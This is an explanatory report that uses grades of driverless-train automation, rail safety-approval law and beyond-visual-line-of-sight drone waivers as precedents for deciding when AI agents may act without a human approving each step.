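# Driverless trains and beyond-visual-line-of-sight drones as precedents for approving AI agent autonomy

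## What changes when nobody is watching a train, a drone or an AI agent?

Driverless trains carry passengers on urban metro lines with nobody in the cab, and the most automated lines have no staff on board. Beyond-visual-line-of-sight (BVLOS) drones fly where neither the pilot nor an observer can see them. In both fields, someone has had to decide when a machine may run without the person who used to keep it safe. Railways have faced that decision since at least 1987, when the driverless Docklands Light Railway opened in London. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) faces it whenever an operator asks to fly a drone out of sight. Companies now face a similar decision with AI agents, which are software systems that use an AI model and tools to carry out tasks, when they let an agent act without a person approving each step.

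Some metro trains accelerate, brake and hold a safe speed automatically but still have a driver in the front cab. In *Railway applications* (2014), an earlier edition of an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard, the driver of such a train watches the track and stops the train if something dangerous appears, such as a passenger who has fallen from the platform. If the driver were removed and nothing else changed, the train would keep to its timetable just as well but would not stop for the passenger.

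A drone inspects a power line while its pilot watches the camera feed on a screen. Beside the pilot, a visual observer watches the drone and the sky around it. When a crop-spraying plane comes in low over the trees, the observer shouts and the pilot brings the drone down. The following month, the company moves the pilot to an office and stops using an observer. The drone flies the same line with the same camera, but nobody is there to notice an approaching plane.

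In the last case, a coding agent works on a company's computers. It shows each command to an engineer and waits for her to click "approve" before running it. The engineer is a human approver, a person who must accept an AI agent's proposed action before the agent carries it out. One command would delete a folder that she happens to know holds the only copy of some customer records, so she refuses. Some weeks later, her team turns off the approval step because it slows everyone down. The AI model, the tools and the computers stay the same, but the next command of that kind runs without anyone reviewing it.

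These examples are simplified, and a real metro would add a good deal of equipment before it ran trains with nobody in the cab. But they show that a system, meaning the machine together with the people around it, can become more dangerous even when the machine itself doesn't change.

### What the person was doing

The driver, the observer and the engineer each performed a safety function, a task that someone or something must do correctly to prevent or limit harm. When the person is removed, the task is still necessary, and it goes undone unless something else takes it over.

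IEC 62267, first published as IEC's *Railway applications* (2009), is built on this idea. It covers the safety requirements needed to make up for an absent driver or attendant. Slovenia's standards body reissued the text unchanged as SIST's *Railway applications* (2010). Its introduction explains that the drafters compiled the list of dangers by taking the functions that drivers and staff perform on a conventional line and asking what follows when automation or some other safeguard has to perform them.

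Some of those functions are easy to miss because nobody ever wrote them down. Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, makes this point in its guidance on trains without staff, *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024). A driver also notices track defects, failing infrastructure and severe weather, and staff on board respond to how people behave. The regulator asks railways to consider how they will cover these functions too, and it wants an outcome "at least as good" as the one with people. This is demanding because a railway can only show that it has replaced a function if it knows the function existed. The problem is worse for the engineer in the third case, because her job was to click a button and the description of that job doesn't mention remembering where the customer records are.

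Four more terms complete the basic vocabulary.

A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm if nothing intervenes, such as a person on the track, a low-flying plane near a drone, or a command aimed at the wrong folder. IEC's *Railway applications* (2011), a technical report that accompanies IEC 62267, lists hazards of train operation with their causes, their triggers and the safeguards that might compensate for having no driver in the cab. It does not specify which safeguards a given railway needs, because the acceptable level of remaining risk varies with the local safety culture.

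A *safe state* is a condition that a system can enter after a fault and in which harm is unlikely. For a train, this usually means standing still. In its guidance, the Office of Rail and Road wants an unattended train that derails to detect the derailment and apply its own brakes. A train that has stopped between stations may not move again until its on-board control system confirms that moving is safe. If no confirmation arrives within a set time, the railway treats the train as failed and starts its recovery procedure. Stopping does not resolve every emergency, and the same guidance has separate sections on fires, stalled trains and passengers who let themselves out onto the track. A safe state is harder for a drone to reach, because it has to come down somewhere. Halting a coding agent can be harmless, or it can leave a half-finished database change that is worse than completing the change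 or never starting it.

*Operating conditions* are the places, tasks, speeds, tools and limits for which an approval holds. IEC 62267 covers urban trains on an exclusive guideway, a track shared with no other traffic, and excludes intercity and mainline services. An operator might want to fly the inspection drone along one power line, below a stated height and in daylight. The coding agent might be limited to one code repository and a test server with no customer data.

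A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. The drone's safety case would have to list the low-flying plane as a hazard, describe what replaces the observer, and provide evidence that the replacement works along that line and at that height. Good results over a different landscape would be only limited evidence of this.

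Unattended train operation means that the train needs no staff on board, but a control centre still supervises the line. When obstacle detection stops an unattended train, the Office of Rail and Road expects an authorised person to record the suspected cause, how it was resolved and that it is safe to continue before the train moves again. Passengers must be able to speak to a controller in an emergency. People still have a safety role, but they now handle exceptions from a distance instead of watching the track from the front of the train.

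### The rail standards and the drone rules

The common vocabulary for train automation comes from IEC 62290-1, whose third edition is IEC's *Railway applications* (2025). It defines the concepts behind control systems for urban passenger lines, including the grade of automation (GoA), which is the result of "sharing responsibility for given basic functions of train operation between operations staff and system". The scale runs from GoA0, where a driver proceeds by sight, to GoA4, which is unattended train operation. The standard is largely a procurement aid that gives transport authorities a description to put into a request for proposals. It notes that its use of terms such as "safety-related command" is not based on a hazard analysis. IEC 62267 covers safety for the driverless and unattended grades. It lists a minimum set of hazards, but a railway can omit the safeguard for a listed hazard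 if its own risk analysis shows that the risk is tolerable without it.

American rules for small drones, those under 55 pounds, assume that someone can see the aircraft. With no pilot on board, a person on the ground has to look out for other traffic. According to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, an operator who wants to fly without that person must obtain a waiver or an exemption from the FAA. A waiver allows a named operator to depart from a named rule under stated conditions. The operator must show, among other things, how the drone's equipment and procedures will find other aircraft and keep it away from them, which is known as "detect and avoid". In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule for routine flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) says the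 rule would move away from case-by-case exemptions for work such as infrastructure inspection. The agency has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

### Describing autonomy and approving it

A railway grade of automation records which functions staff perform and which the technical system performs, not whether a train has permission to run that way. A line is at GoA4 if the technical system, with the control centre behind it, performs all the listed functions, however well it performs them and whether or not any official has reviewed it. The IEC has no power to require a driver. It describes its publications as "recommendations for international use" and leaves the transport authority to decide how to apply them.

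Grades of automation classify railways, but the duty to prove something or ask for approval comes from law. The Office of Rail and Road reprints the table of grades from the British edition of IEC 62267, then tells railways planning for GoA2 or above that they must carry out a comprehensive risk assessment. It cites the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006 and the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999 as the source of that requirement.

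A grade of automation can acquire legal weight, but only if somebody with authority gives it that weight. A regulator can use the grades to specify which railways its guidance covers, as the British one does. A transport authority can bind its supplier to the standard by writing it into a contract. National standards bodies in Europe had to publish IEC 62267 as a national standard by July 2010, but they owed that duty to their European committee, and publication did not make the standard law. National laws and the safety regulator take precedence over the standard wherever it applies.

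Regulators can also approve drone flights without using an autonomy scale. The FAA requires that someone be able to see the aircraft, but it can grant or refuse a waiver of that rule without first rating the drone's autonomy on a scale from zero to four.

AI agents already have autonomy scales. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as how far its developers have designed it to operate without its user's involvement. It distinguishes five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The user in this scheme may be another AI system, so an "approver" need not be human. Like the railway grades, the scheme describes well who does what. If a company announces that its agent needs only an observer, a customer learns how little the user will do, but not whether anyone has examined what happens when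 the user stops doing the rest. The paper suggests that a third-party body could issue "autonomy certificates" to developers, but this is an academic proposal and creates no duty to apply for one.

### A better machine, a wider area, a missing person

People often call a system "more autonomous" after any of three separate changes: the machine becomes more capable, its owner uses it in more places or for more tasks, or a person who performed a safety function is no longer there.

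| | More capable machine | Wider area of use | Person removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metro train | Engineers fit better brakes | The line gains four stations | The driver leaves the cab |
| Inspection drone | The drone gets a sharper camera | The operator takes on lines in the next county | The observer goes home and the pilot moves to an office |
| Coding agent | The developer swaps in a newer AI model | The agent gains access to the billing system | The engineer stops approving commands |

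The Docklands Light Railway shows that a railway can be able to run without staff on board and still keep them there. Its builders designed it to run without drivers and also made it capable of running unattended. The Office of Rail and Road still places it nominally at GoA3, the grade at which staff have tasks on the train, but notes that it could technically run unattended, at GoA4, if required.

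Feng and colleagues make the same separation for software. They describe how an agent could work at different levels of autonomy with the same model, tools, computer and user request. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They also imagine an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision. That agent has a great deal of autonomy, but few people would worry about it because it can do so little.

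IEC 62290-1 also treats these changes separately, with one clause on raising the grade of automation and another on adding new parts of a line. When a railway converts an existing line to driverless running, IEC 62267 excludes the line's existing risks and focuses on the added equipment and, possibly, the transition.

Real projects combine unattended operation with other changes, which is why people still confuse them. Glasgow's Subway sought the capability for unattended operation through a programme that also brought new trains, new signalling, a new control centre and platform-edge barriers. Better equipment is also the usual argument for removing the person. That argument can be sound, but it has to address the particular functions the person performed. For example, a newer AI model may write better code but have no more information than the old one about where the customer records are.

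Railways and the FAA have had to decide whether a system can run without a person watching it. If any of their decisions carries over to AI agents, it is this one. Other changes to the system matter most after that person is gone. While an engineer still reads an agent's commands, she may catch a new model's odd mistakes or the surprises of an unfamiliar system. Once she stops, every upgrade and extension takes effect without her review, and the argument that justified removing her may no longer apply to the system that is running.

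## Which safety tasks pass from the driver to the system at each grade?

The standard IEC 62267 has a table of twelve basic functions of train operation, with a column for each grade of automation. The Office of Rail and Road reprints the table and expects railways to use it to work out how far a driver, an attendant or the system alone fulfils each function.

In the version below, "staff" means that operations staff are responsible for the function, and "system" means that technical equipment performs it.

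| Function | GoA0 | GoA1 | GoA2 | GoA3 | GoA4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Set a safe route | Staff (system controls points) | System | System | System | System |
| 2. Keep trains apart | Staff | System | System | System | System |
| 3. Keep to a safe speed | Staff | Staff (system supervises in part) | System | System | System |
| 4. Accelerate and brake | Staff | Staff | System | System | System |
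| 5. Avoid hitting obstacles | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
| 6. Avoid hitting people | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
| 7. Control the passenger doors | Staff | Staff | Staff | Either | System |
| 8. Protect people at the platform gap and between cars | Staff | Staff | Staff | Either | System |
| 9. Make sure it is safe to start | Staff | Staff | Staff | Either | System |
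| 10. Put trains into service and take them out | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| 11. Monitor the train's condition | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| 12. Detect and handle emergencies | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System, control-centre staff or both |

The first three functions are mostly the work of signalling. On a safe route, the points (the movable rails that steer a train onto one track or another) are set correctly and no other train can cut across. Separation keeps a train off any stretch of track that another train occupies, and speed supervision keeps a train within its speed limit. The fourth function is driving in the everyday sense. The fifth and sixth both consist of watching the track ahead and stopping in time.

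Functions seven to nine cover the station stop, where passengers can get caught in a door or fall between the train and the platform. The tenth covers starting a train up for the day's work and putting it away afterwards, and the eleventh covers noticing faults. The last row is much broader than the others and includes diagnostics, fire, smoke, derailment, passengers' emergency calls and evacuation.

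The system performs none of the twelve functions in full at GoA0, two at GoA1 and four at GoA2. At GoA3 it performs six, and either staff or the system can take on three more. At GoA4 it performs eleven and shares the twelfth with people in the control centre.

The British regulator's copy of the table lists only three tasks for the system at GoA2, because it leaves acceleration and braking with staff. The original IEC 62267 and its European version, SIST (2010), both assign acceleration and braking to the system at that grade. Automatic control of both is also part of the definition of GoA2, so the regulator's entry looks like a copying error. The discrepancy makes little difference to safety, because IEC 62290-1 uses accelerating and braking to hold a set speed as its example of control that is *not* safety-related. Its example of safety-related control is applying the emergency brakes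 when a train exceeds its speed limit, which belongs to the third row.

### The steps are unequal

Between GoA1 and GoA2, control of speed and acceleration passes to the system, while the driver still watches the track from the front cab. Between GoA2 and GoA3, two more functions must pass to the system, both of which required somebody to look out of the front window. IEC 62290-1 therefore calls for additional measures at GoA3.

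The number of tasks that must pass to the system between GoA3 and GoA4 depends on the railway. If attendants on a GoA3 line still close the doors, watch the gap and give the signal to leave, five functions and a share of the emergency handling must pass to the system. If a line has already automated those three station tasks, only two functions and the emergency handling remain. Both lines are GoA3, so a passenger can't tell from the grade alone whether an attendant or the system is checking the doors.

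A GoA3 train can therefore still need an attendant. Under IEC 62267, "driverless" means that staff are on board but do not accelerate, brake or watch the track. Even when the doors are automatic, staff still do the tasks in the last three rows. *The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation Incorporating EU-RAIL Results* describes the attendant's job at this grade as dealing with emergencies, operating the doors and helping passengers.

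According to a note under the table, a technical system may carry out a function for which staff are responsible. On a GoA2 train, for example, the system may open and close the doors while staff remain responsible for a safe departure. The grade sets the minimum that the system must do, and a railway can automate more without moving up a grade.

A driver's work can also change while the driver's responsibilities stay the same. At GoA2 the driver still holds eight of the twelve functions but has much less to do. *Automation in Railway*, by Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich, finds that staff at this grade have fewer active tasks and mostly monitor the equipment. *D32.4* (2026), a report from Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, links this change to underload, fatigue, boredom and loss of skill among drivers. That finding comes from a desk analysis of Swedish conditions,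 so it identifies a risk without measuring how much worse drivers become at spotting hazards. The risk bears directly on rows five and six of the table, which list "staff" at both GoA1 and GoA2, even though a driver who has sat through an hour of automatic running may be less ready to brake than one who has been driving.

### How one row becomes a set of conditions

A driver or platform attendant can perform the table's task "Ensure safe starting conditions" by looking around. For equipment to do this, a railway has to define "safe", and the Office of Rail and Road gives different conditions for different places.

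A train entering service needs permission from the signalling system, and it must be unable to move until its on-board control system also confirms that moving is safe. No emergency alarm may be outstanding on the train or elsewhere in the system, all external doors must be closed and locked, and no maintenance or technical restriction may still apply to the train.

At a platform, the regulator adds conditions about the people who have just got on and off. Every train door and every gate in any platform barrier must be closed, secured and unobstructed. Equipment must also check for obstacles on the track ahead and along the whole gap between train and platform. Where there is a barrier, the check covers the space between it and the train, because a person could be trapped there with both sets of doors shut.

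In each case the train does not move unless it receives positive confirmation. A driver may reasonably set off because nothing looks wrong, but an unattended train can't rely on that, since a broken sensor would also report nothing wrong.

The doors may open only when the train is stationary, correctly positioned at the platform and held by its brakes, with confirmation from the on-board system. If something blocks them as they close, they must stop and open again. After a set number of failed attempts, the controllers receive an alarm and the doors stay open until an authorised person resets them. The regulator wants the train to be incapable of moving, "either automatically or by human intervention", while an obstruction remains, so a controller can't send it off even if they feel sure that the sensor is wrong.

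For rows five and six, the regulator expects an unattended train to detect obstacles in its path and brake automatically, where safety requires it and so far as is reasonably practicable. The detection range must grow with the train's speed. At a constant deceleration *a*, a train moving at speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance. With an illustrative deceleration of one metre per second squared, a train at 36 km/h stops in 50 metres and a train at 72 km/h in 200 metres, plus the distance each covers while the equipment reacts. A detector with a range of 100 metres would therefore protect people in front of the first train but not the second.

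On-board detection is only one way to perform the tasks in these rows. The safeguards in IEC 62267 include fences along the track, intrusion detectors, obstacle detectors beside the line and enclosed platforms. A railway that keeps people off the track has less need to detect them from the train. This helps explain why metros, which don't share their tracks with other traffic, are easier to automate than other railways.

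An authorised, competent person has to record the cause and its resolution before a train stopped by obstacle detection moves again. Suppose the detector registers an object in a tunnel and then no longer detects it. The object could have been a sheet of plastic, or a person who is now lying beside the wheels. A driver in the cab would often know which. Without a driver, somebody else has to find out, and requiring a written resolution makes it harder to clear the alarm just because the track now looks empty. The regulator wants the same kind of record after repeated door failures and after a passenger forces a door open.

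The rules are stricter still if obstacle detection triggers while any part of the train is alongside the platform. The train must make an emergency stop and raise an alarm in the control room, and no other train may enter that platform until competent staff have identified the cause and reset the system. Derailment detection must work at all times, even in depots. It must apply the brakes and alert the controllers, so that they or the system can stop other trains approaching the spot.

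The emergency row is the hardest to turn into conditions, because the right response to an alarm depends on where the train is. If a passenger sets off an alarm while the train is stopped at a platform, the train stays there until controllers release it. If the train is pulling out and any part of it is still at the platform, it stops. Once it has left the station, controllers direct it to the next suitable point or station, where emergency services can reach it. If someone uses a platform alarm when no train is there, the next train has to come in slowly enough for its obstacle detection to stop it before it hits anything on the track.

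### What drivers do that the table leaves out

The functions above are all written down, but drivers also perform unwritten ones, such as noticing track defects or responding to passengers' behaviour. The regulator suggests that on-train sensors, or cameras at critical points along the line, might take over some of this work.

Two studies examined the work of Helsinki metro drivers before a planned conversion to full automation. *Unraveling Metro Train Driver's Work* used interviews with drivers, field observation and a workshop on the collected material, and found a diverse job that went well beyond accelerating, braking and opening doors. *Hidden roles of the train driver*, which draws on three linked studies, concludes that there is "much more to driving the metro train than meets the eye". Interviews and observation can establish that drivers do these things, but they are less good at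 showing how often an accident would follow if nobody did. A railway deciding what to replace would want to know both.

Some of the regulator's requirements for unattended lines seem to replace tasks of this kind. If unattended running has stopped for more than 24 hours, a train must travel the whole line to check that it is clear before unattended trains can carry passengers again. If this inspection train is itself unattended, it must carry no passengers and go slowly enough to stop before hitting anything it detects. On an ordinary line, the first driver of the morning makes this check by watching the track while driving.

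A driver can also feel the wheels lose their grip on slippery rails and start braking earlier for the next station. On an unattended line, the system has to detect low adhesion and alert the controllers, who need a plan for running trains in those conditions.

Passengers' behaviour creates further tasks. Staff or equipment must check that nobody is asleep in a carriage before the train leaves for the depot. If passengers force a door open between stations, perhaps after a long delay, the train must make an emergency stop if it is moving. The controllers must receive an alert so that they can stop other trains, and the electricity supply must go off in case people climb down onto the track. If the equipment finds that the intercom has failed in even one carriage, it must report an emergency, because there are no staff on board and the intercom is the passengers' only link to people who can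 help them.

The unwritten list is longer on an open railway. Gurnik and colleagues describe planned tests, without results yet, on a regional line in Czechia about 20 kilometres long, with unprotected level crossings and no barrier beside the track. Their experimental railcar carries cameras, laser scanners and other sensors meant to recognise road vehicles on the crossings and livestock near the rails, and to adapt to poor visibility. The existing European train control system keeps trains within their speed limits and permitted distance but was not designed to handle obstacles, so the project adds a layer of software between it and the new equipment. On an open line, a single word like "obstacles" can cover many different hazards, and anyone drawing up a similar table for an AI agent would face the same difficulty.

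### Where the staff go

In the GoA4 column, only the entry for emergencies still includes people. They work in the control centre, and IEC 62290-1 counts them as operations staff, along with drivers and platform supervisors. A train with no operations staff on board can therefore depend on several elsewhere. Intelligent Transport's *Automated Metros* describes the same division, with either control-centre staff or the system dealing with emergencies.

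Under the British guidance, controllers must be able to see that a line is running unattended. When an alarm goes off on a train, their screen must immediately show the relevant camera picture. If a train reports a serious fault, they may have to choose between stopping it immediately and taking it out of service at the next good opportunity. During an emergency at a station, they must be able to hold trains outside or send them through without stopping. If there is a fire near the line, no unattended train may enter the area until a competent person has recorded the fire's suspected cause and stated in the record that it poses no risk to the train and its passengers and that it is safe to continue past it.

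Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich identify the remote train operator as a new role at GoA3 and GoA4. Gurnik and colleagues plan to test remote driving both as a fallback when the automation fails and for particular jobs such as shunting. In Nuremberg, according to *AUTOMATION MYTH #1*, former drivers retrained as service staff who advise passengers in stations and step in quickly when the automated metro has a problem.

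Driving skills also remain necessary. When an unattended train breaks down, the regulator allows a qualified person to drive it from an onboard console, or a remote operator to move it at limited speed with a clear view of the track. Another train can also retrieve it. The person at the console fits the current edition of IEC 62290-1, under which a "train operator" may be someone on board who is merely able to drive when the normal system is not working properly.

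Moving work to the control centre can overload the people already there. In a Dutch simulation reported by Europe's Rail, automatic driving increased the workload of traffic and network controllers because the information it produced did not match their existing traffic management system and procedures. The trains ran at GoA2, with drivers still in the cab, so the study does not show how controllers would cope without them. It suggests that a railway should measure the extra work before also making controllers responsible for the emergencies that drivers handle.

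Controllers also work with less information than drivers. A driver can smell smoke or hear shouting, but a controller several kilometres away knows only what the equipment transmits. The regulator therefore expects that when a train loses power in a tunnel, the link between the control centre and every carriage will keep working for at least as long as the operator's worst foreseeable incident would last.

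## What must a railway prove before the driver leaves?

Until 2006, a British metro needed government inspectors' approval before it brought new or altered equipment into use. *The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006* (ROGS) ended that arrangement. The duty to ensure a railway is safe passed to the companies responsible for it, according to the Office of Rail and Road's 2017 safety principles. A metro that wants to remove its drivers now assembles most of the proof itself and appoints someone independent to check it. The regulator's remaining decision concerns the operator's arrangements more than the trains.

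### The British route

Regulation 19 of ROGS applies to railways at every grade of automation. The operator must make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks to people's safety and carry out the measures the assessment identifies. It must also record its calculations and assumptions, and review the assessment if it suspects the assessment no longer holds or if the matters assessed change significantly. An assessment for a line with drivers may well assume that the driver will see a person on the track and brake. Removing the driver makes that assumption false, so the operator has to redo every part of the assessment that depends on it.

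A metro may also need safety verification. Under the Office of Rail and Road's *A Guide to ROGS*, a project outside the mainline network needs it if two conditions are met. The risk must be new, or new to that railway, and it must be a significant new risk or a significant increase in an old one. An obstacle detector that replaces a driver's eyes would probably meet both. The operator must then draw up a written scheme and appoint an "independent competent person" early enough to help set the criteria. This person checks that the design meets the relevant standards, that the contractors have built and tested it properly, and that the operator has arrangements for running and maintaining it.

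The Office of Rail and Road's *Safety verification (for non-mainline transport operators)* allows in-house verification if the verifier reports directly to senior management, had no part in designing the project and gains nothing personally from finishing it quickly. It describes the verifier's job as helping the operator go through the right processes. The verifier doesn't certify that the result is safe. Operators don't have to notify the regulator of these projects, and the regulator inspects only a sample of them.

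Regulation 6 of ROGS requires safety verification for new or altered vehicles and infrastructure, which leaves a gap for driverless trains. Suppose a metro already owns trains that can run unattended but keeps an attendant on each one. If it withdraws the attendants and alters nothing else, it removes a safety function without changing any equipment, so the wording of regulation 6 does not appear to require verification. The metro would still have to review its risk assessment.

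It would probably need the regulator's permission too, under a different part of ROGS. A company that manages railway infrastructure must hold a safety authorisation, which lasts up to five years. It cannot make a substantial change, including a change to its principles of operation, until the regulator has amended the authorisation. The Office of Rail and Road's guide gives "introducing fully automated systems to manage safety-critical work" as an example. The company must consult its staff's safety representatives and send the application to the recognised trade unions and passenger groups, which have 28 days to comment. The regulator has four months to decide and must give reasons. The company can appeal against a refusal to the Secretary of State, but unions and passenger groups can't appeal against an approval.

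The regulator judges whether the operator has given enough evidence of its safety management system (the organisation and procedures it uses to control risk) and of its provisions for safe design, maintenance and operation. ROGS contains no separate approval for a metro's obstacle detector. Tramways, and systems on which no train may exceed 40 km/h, don't need an authorisation, but must still manage and assess their risks.

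There is little evidence on whether independent verification works as well for metros as inspectors' approval did. The Department for Transport and the Office of Rail and Road's *Second post implementation review of the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems* concluded that ROGS was working well and recommended keeping it. The review drew on a 2021 survey that was sent to around 400 people and received 32 replies. None came from a metro, a trade union or a passenger group, so the survey can't show how independent verification has performed on the railways most likely to remove their drivers.

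### Who decides that a change is significant?

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (European Commission, 2013) sets out a more detailed procedure. It covers technical, operational and organisational changes, so withdrawing an attendant can count as a change even if the equipment stays the same. It does not cover metros, which are excluded from the EU's 2016 railway safety directive and remain under national law. Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU, and the Office of Rail and Road notes that operators must read it together with the legislation that corrected it for use outside the Union. In Britain it applies to the mainline, while metros use safety verification.

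The company making the change, which the regulation calls the proposer, decides whether the change is significant unless a national rule determines this. It first asks whether the change affects safety and, if so, uses expert judgement and the six criteria in Article 4(2).

| Criterion | What the company has to judge |
|---|---|
| Failure consequence | The worst credible result if the changed system fails, allowing for safeguards outside it |
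| Novelty | Whether the change is new to the rail industry or to the company |
| Complexity | How complicated the change is |
| Monitoring | Whether the company would be unable to monitor the change in use and intervene |
| Reversibility | Whether the company would be unable to return to the old system |
| Additionality | Whether the change adds to recent safety-related changes that the company judged not significant |

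A company might want to move a suburban line on a national network from GoA2 to GoA4. The worst credible failure is that a train carrying several hundred passengers doesn't detect an obstruction and hits it at speed. At GoA2, the driver was a safeguard against this. Fences may remain, but they don't keep a fallen tree off the track or a car off a level crossing.

The change also appears significant because it is novel and complex. The company has never run a train without a driver, and although unattended metros have run for decades, few lines resemble this one. Eight of the twelve basic functions move from staff to equipment or the control centre, and the new equipment has to work with the existing signalling, doors and brakes.

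The next two criteria depend on how the company carries out the change. An unattended train can record more than a driver would report, which makes monitoring easier. But the recordings cover only what the sensors detect, so they might not show a near miss with a person the sensors failed to detect. Reversibility decreases with time. If the trains keep their cabs and the drivers stay qualified, the company could go back to using drivers within days. Two years later, if the drivers have taken other jobs and new trains have no cabs, going back might take years.

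Additionality prevents a company from splitting one large change into several small ones. It might automate a line's doors one year, replace platform staff with cameras the next and then move its controllers to a distant office, reasonably judging each step not significant. When the company proposes to remove the driver, the regulation requires it to consider that change together with any such steps taken since it last applied the full procedure to that part of the railway.

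The regulation doesn't assign weights to the criteria or set a pass mark. For this line, the first three criteria leave little doubt that the change is significant, and a company would struggle to defend calling it "not significant". Smaller changes are harder to judge, such as moving the same line from GoA2 to GoA3 by putting an attendant on every train, or leaving it at GoA2 and lengthening the distance over which drivers rely on automatic running.

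The drawback of letting the proposer decide is that the same company would have to pay for the full procedure. If it decides that the change isn't significant, it only has to keep adequate documents to justify that decision. But the company knows its railway better than an outside authority does, and an authority that had to rule on every new door sensor would have less time for the dangerous changes. EU law also requires the national safety authority to be involved in some cases, such as a new authorisation for a vehicle, so a company can't avoid scrutiny of those projects by deciding that the change isn't significant.

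### Three ways to accept a risk

Once a change is significant, the company has to identify the hazards and show that it controls each one to an acceptable level. It can use a code of practice, compare the system with a similar one already in use, or estimate the risk explicitly. The company chooses the method, and different methods suit different functions.

Doors are a good candidate for a code of practice because railways have long used automatic ones, and written rules cover how they should lock and react to an obstruction. If the code covers the hazard and the company follows it, the company doesn't need to calculate how often a door will injure somebody. But the code must fit the new use. A code that relies on a guard looking along the platform before departure doesn't control the hazard on a train with no guard.

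A comparison needs a reference system, which the European Commission defines as one "proven in use to have an acceptable safety level". An unattended line with platform doors might serve as the reference for another line with the same doors, speeds and crowds. It would be a poor reference for a suburban railway with open platforms, which lacks most of what keeps people off the track on the unattended line.

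Explicit estimation is the usual choice for complex or new systems, and obstacle detection on an open line is both. The company estimates how often the function will fail, how often a failure will lead to an accident and how bad the accident will be. A European Commission amendment adopted in July 2015 set common design targets for electronic systems. If a failure could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, meaning one that typically affects many people and kills several, the company does not have to reduce the risk further once it has shown that the failure occurs no more than once in a billion operating hours. For an accident that typically affects very few people and kills at least one, the permitted rate is a hundred times higher, at once in ten million hours.

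These targets apply only to equipment. The European Commission's definition of a "technical system" excludes human operators and their actions, so there is no such target for the driver whom the equipment replaces or for the controller who takes over part of the driver's work.

An independent assessment body then examines the evidence and reports on whether the system can meet its safety requirements. Like a British verifier, the body can be part of the company it assesses if it is independent and competent enough, but it also needs accreditation or official recognition. The company, not the assessment body, formally accepts the change as safe, and it can disagree with part of the report if it justifies and records its reasons.

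### What goes into the safety case

The Office of Rail and Road lists two European standards as key to the risk analysis of an unattended railway. EN 50126 sets out the process, and EN 50129 covers the evidence for electronic signalling systems.

EN 50126 divides a system's life into twelve phases, from concept to decommissioning. Early on, the railway defines the system, analyses its risks and turns the results into safety requirements. Later it shows that the finished system meets each requirement. Throughout, it keeps a hazard log that records the status of every hazard and who is responsible for controlling it. If the log contains the entry "passenger trapped between train and platform door", a reader should be able to trace it to a requirement, then to a sensor, and then to the test that showed the sensor works.

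A safety case under EN 50129 has six parts. The first defines the system exactly, including its software versions. The second and third describe how the developers managed quality and safety. The fourth, the technical safety report, is usually the core of the argument. The fifth refers to the safety cases of any components or systems that this one relies on, and the sixth draws the conclusion.

In the technical safety report, engineers explain how the system works when nothing is wrong, what it does after each kind of fault, and how it performs under heat, vibration or electrical interference. They also list the conditions users must observe. For example, an obstacle detector might be safe only below 60 km/h and only if somebody cleans its lenses every week. The operator has to write those conditions into its own rules, or the safety argument isn't valid for its line.

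Developers can reuse part of this work. The standard distinguishes safety cases for a product, for a type of application and for one specific installation. A manufacturer can use the same product case for its detector in ten cities, but each city still needs a specific case for its tunnels, curves and trains.

EN 50129 covers electronics, so it is little help in showing that three controllers can handle two evacuations at once. That evidence has to come from exercises, staffing studies and emergency plans, as part of the wider process in EN 50126. A railway's argument for its control room could therefore be weak even if the safety case for its detectors is excellent.

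### One failure in a billion hours

A tolerable hazard rate is the highest frequency at which a railway is prepared to let a hazard arise. Suppose that a metro has 100 trains, each running 6,000 hours a year, and that one safety function fails dangerously once in a billion hours. The fleet runs 100 × 6,000 = 600,000 hours a year. The expected number of dangerous failures is therefore

600,000 × 0.000000001 = 0.0006 a year,

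or about one every 1,700 years. Over a fleet's life of 30 years, the chance of even one such failure is just under 2%. If ten separate functions each had the same failure rate, the metro should expect a dangerous failure of one or another every 170 years or so.

A dangerous failure doesn't always cause an accident. Equipment keeps a train still until its doors have locked, and if it fails, someone gets hurt only if a door is open or a person is caught in it. Engineers set a tolerable failure rate by working backwards from the accident. Suppose the metro will tolerate one death from this cause in 10,000 years. With trains running a total of 600,000 hours a year, that is about 1.7 deaths in ten billion train hours. If one failure in a hundred leads to a death, the equipment can fail a hundred times as often, or about 1.7 times in a hundred million train hours. Both the 10,000 years and the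 "one in a hundred" are assumptions, and an error in either changes the result by the same factor.

The rate then determines how rigorously the function must be developed. The standards use four safety integrity levels. The highest, level 4, applies to functions that are allowed one dangerous failure every 100 million to 1 billion hours. Each lower level allows ten times as many failures. The locking function in the example would be level 3.

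Single components are rarely good enough for the highest levels, so engineers duplicate them. A train might have two obstacle detectors on its front, each of which fails unnoticed once in 100,000 hours on average. If a self-test checks both every hour and the failures are independent, both will be out of action together about once in ten billion hours. If the test runs once a day, this will happen about 2.4 times in a billion hours, which misses the target for catastrophic accidents.

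Independence matters even more. Assume that one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both detectors at once, such as a film of brake dust on their lenses. Both then fail together about once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent and they were tested hourly. For the fleet of 100 trains, that is about once every 17 years. Much of a safety case therefore concerns whether the two channels are separate, because a false assumption about that can affect the result more than any other number in the calculation.

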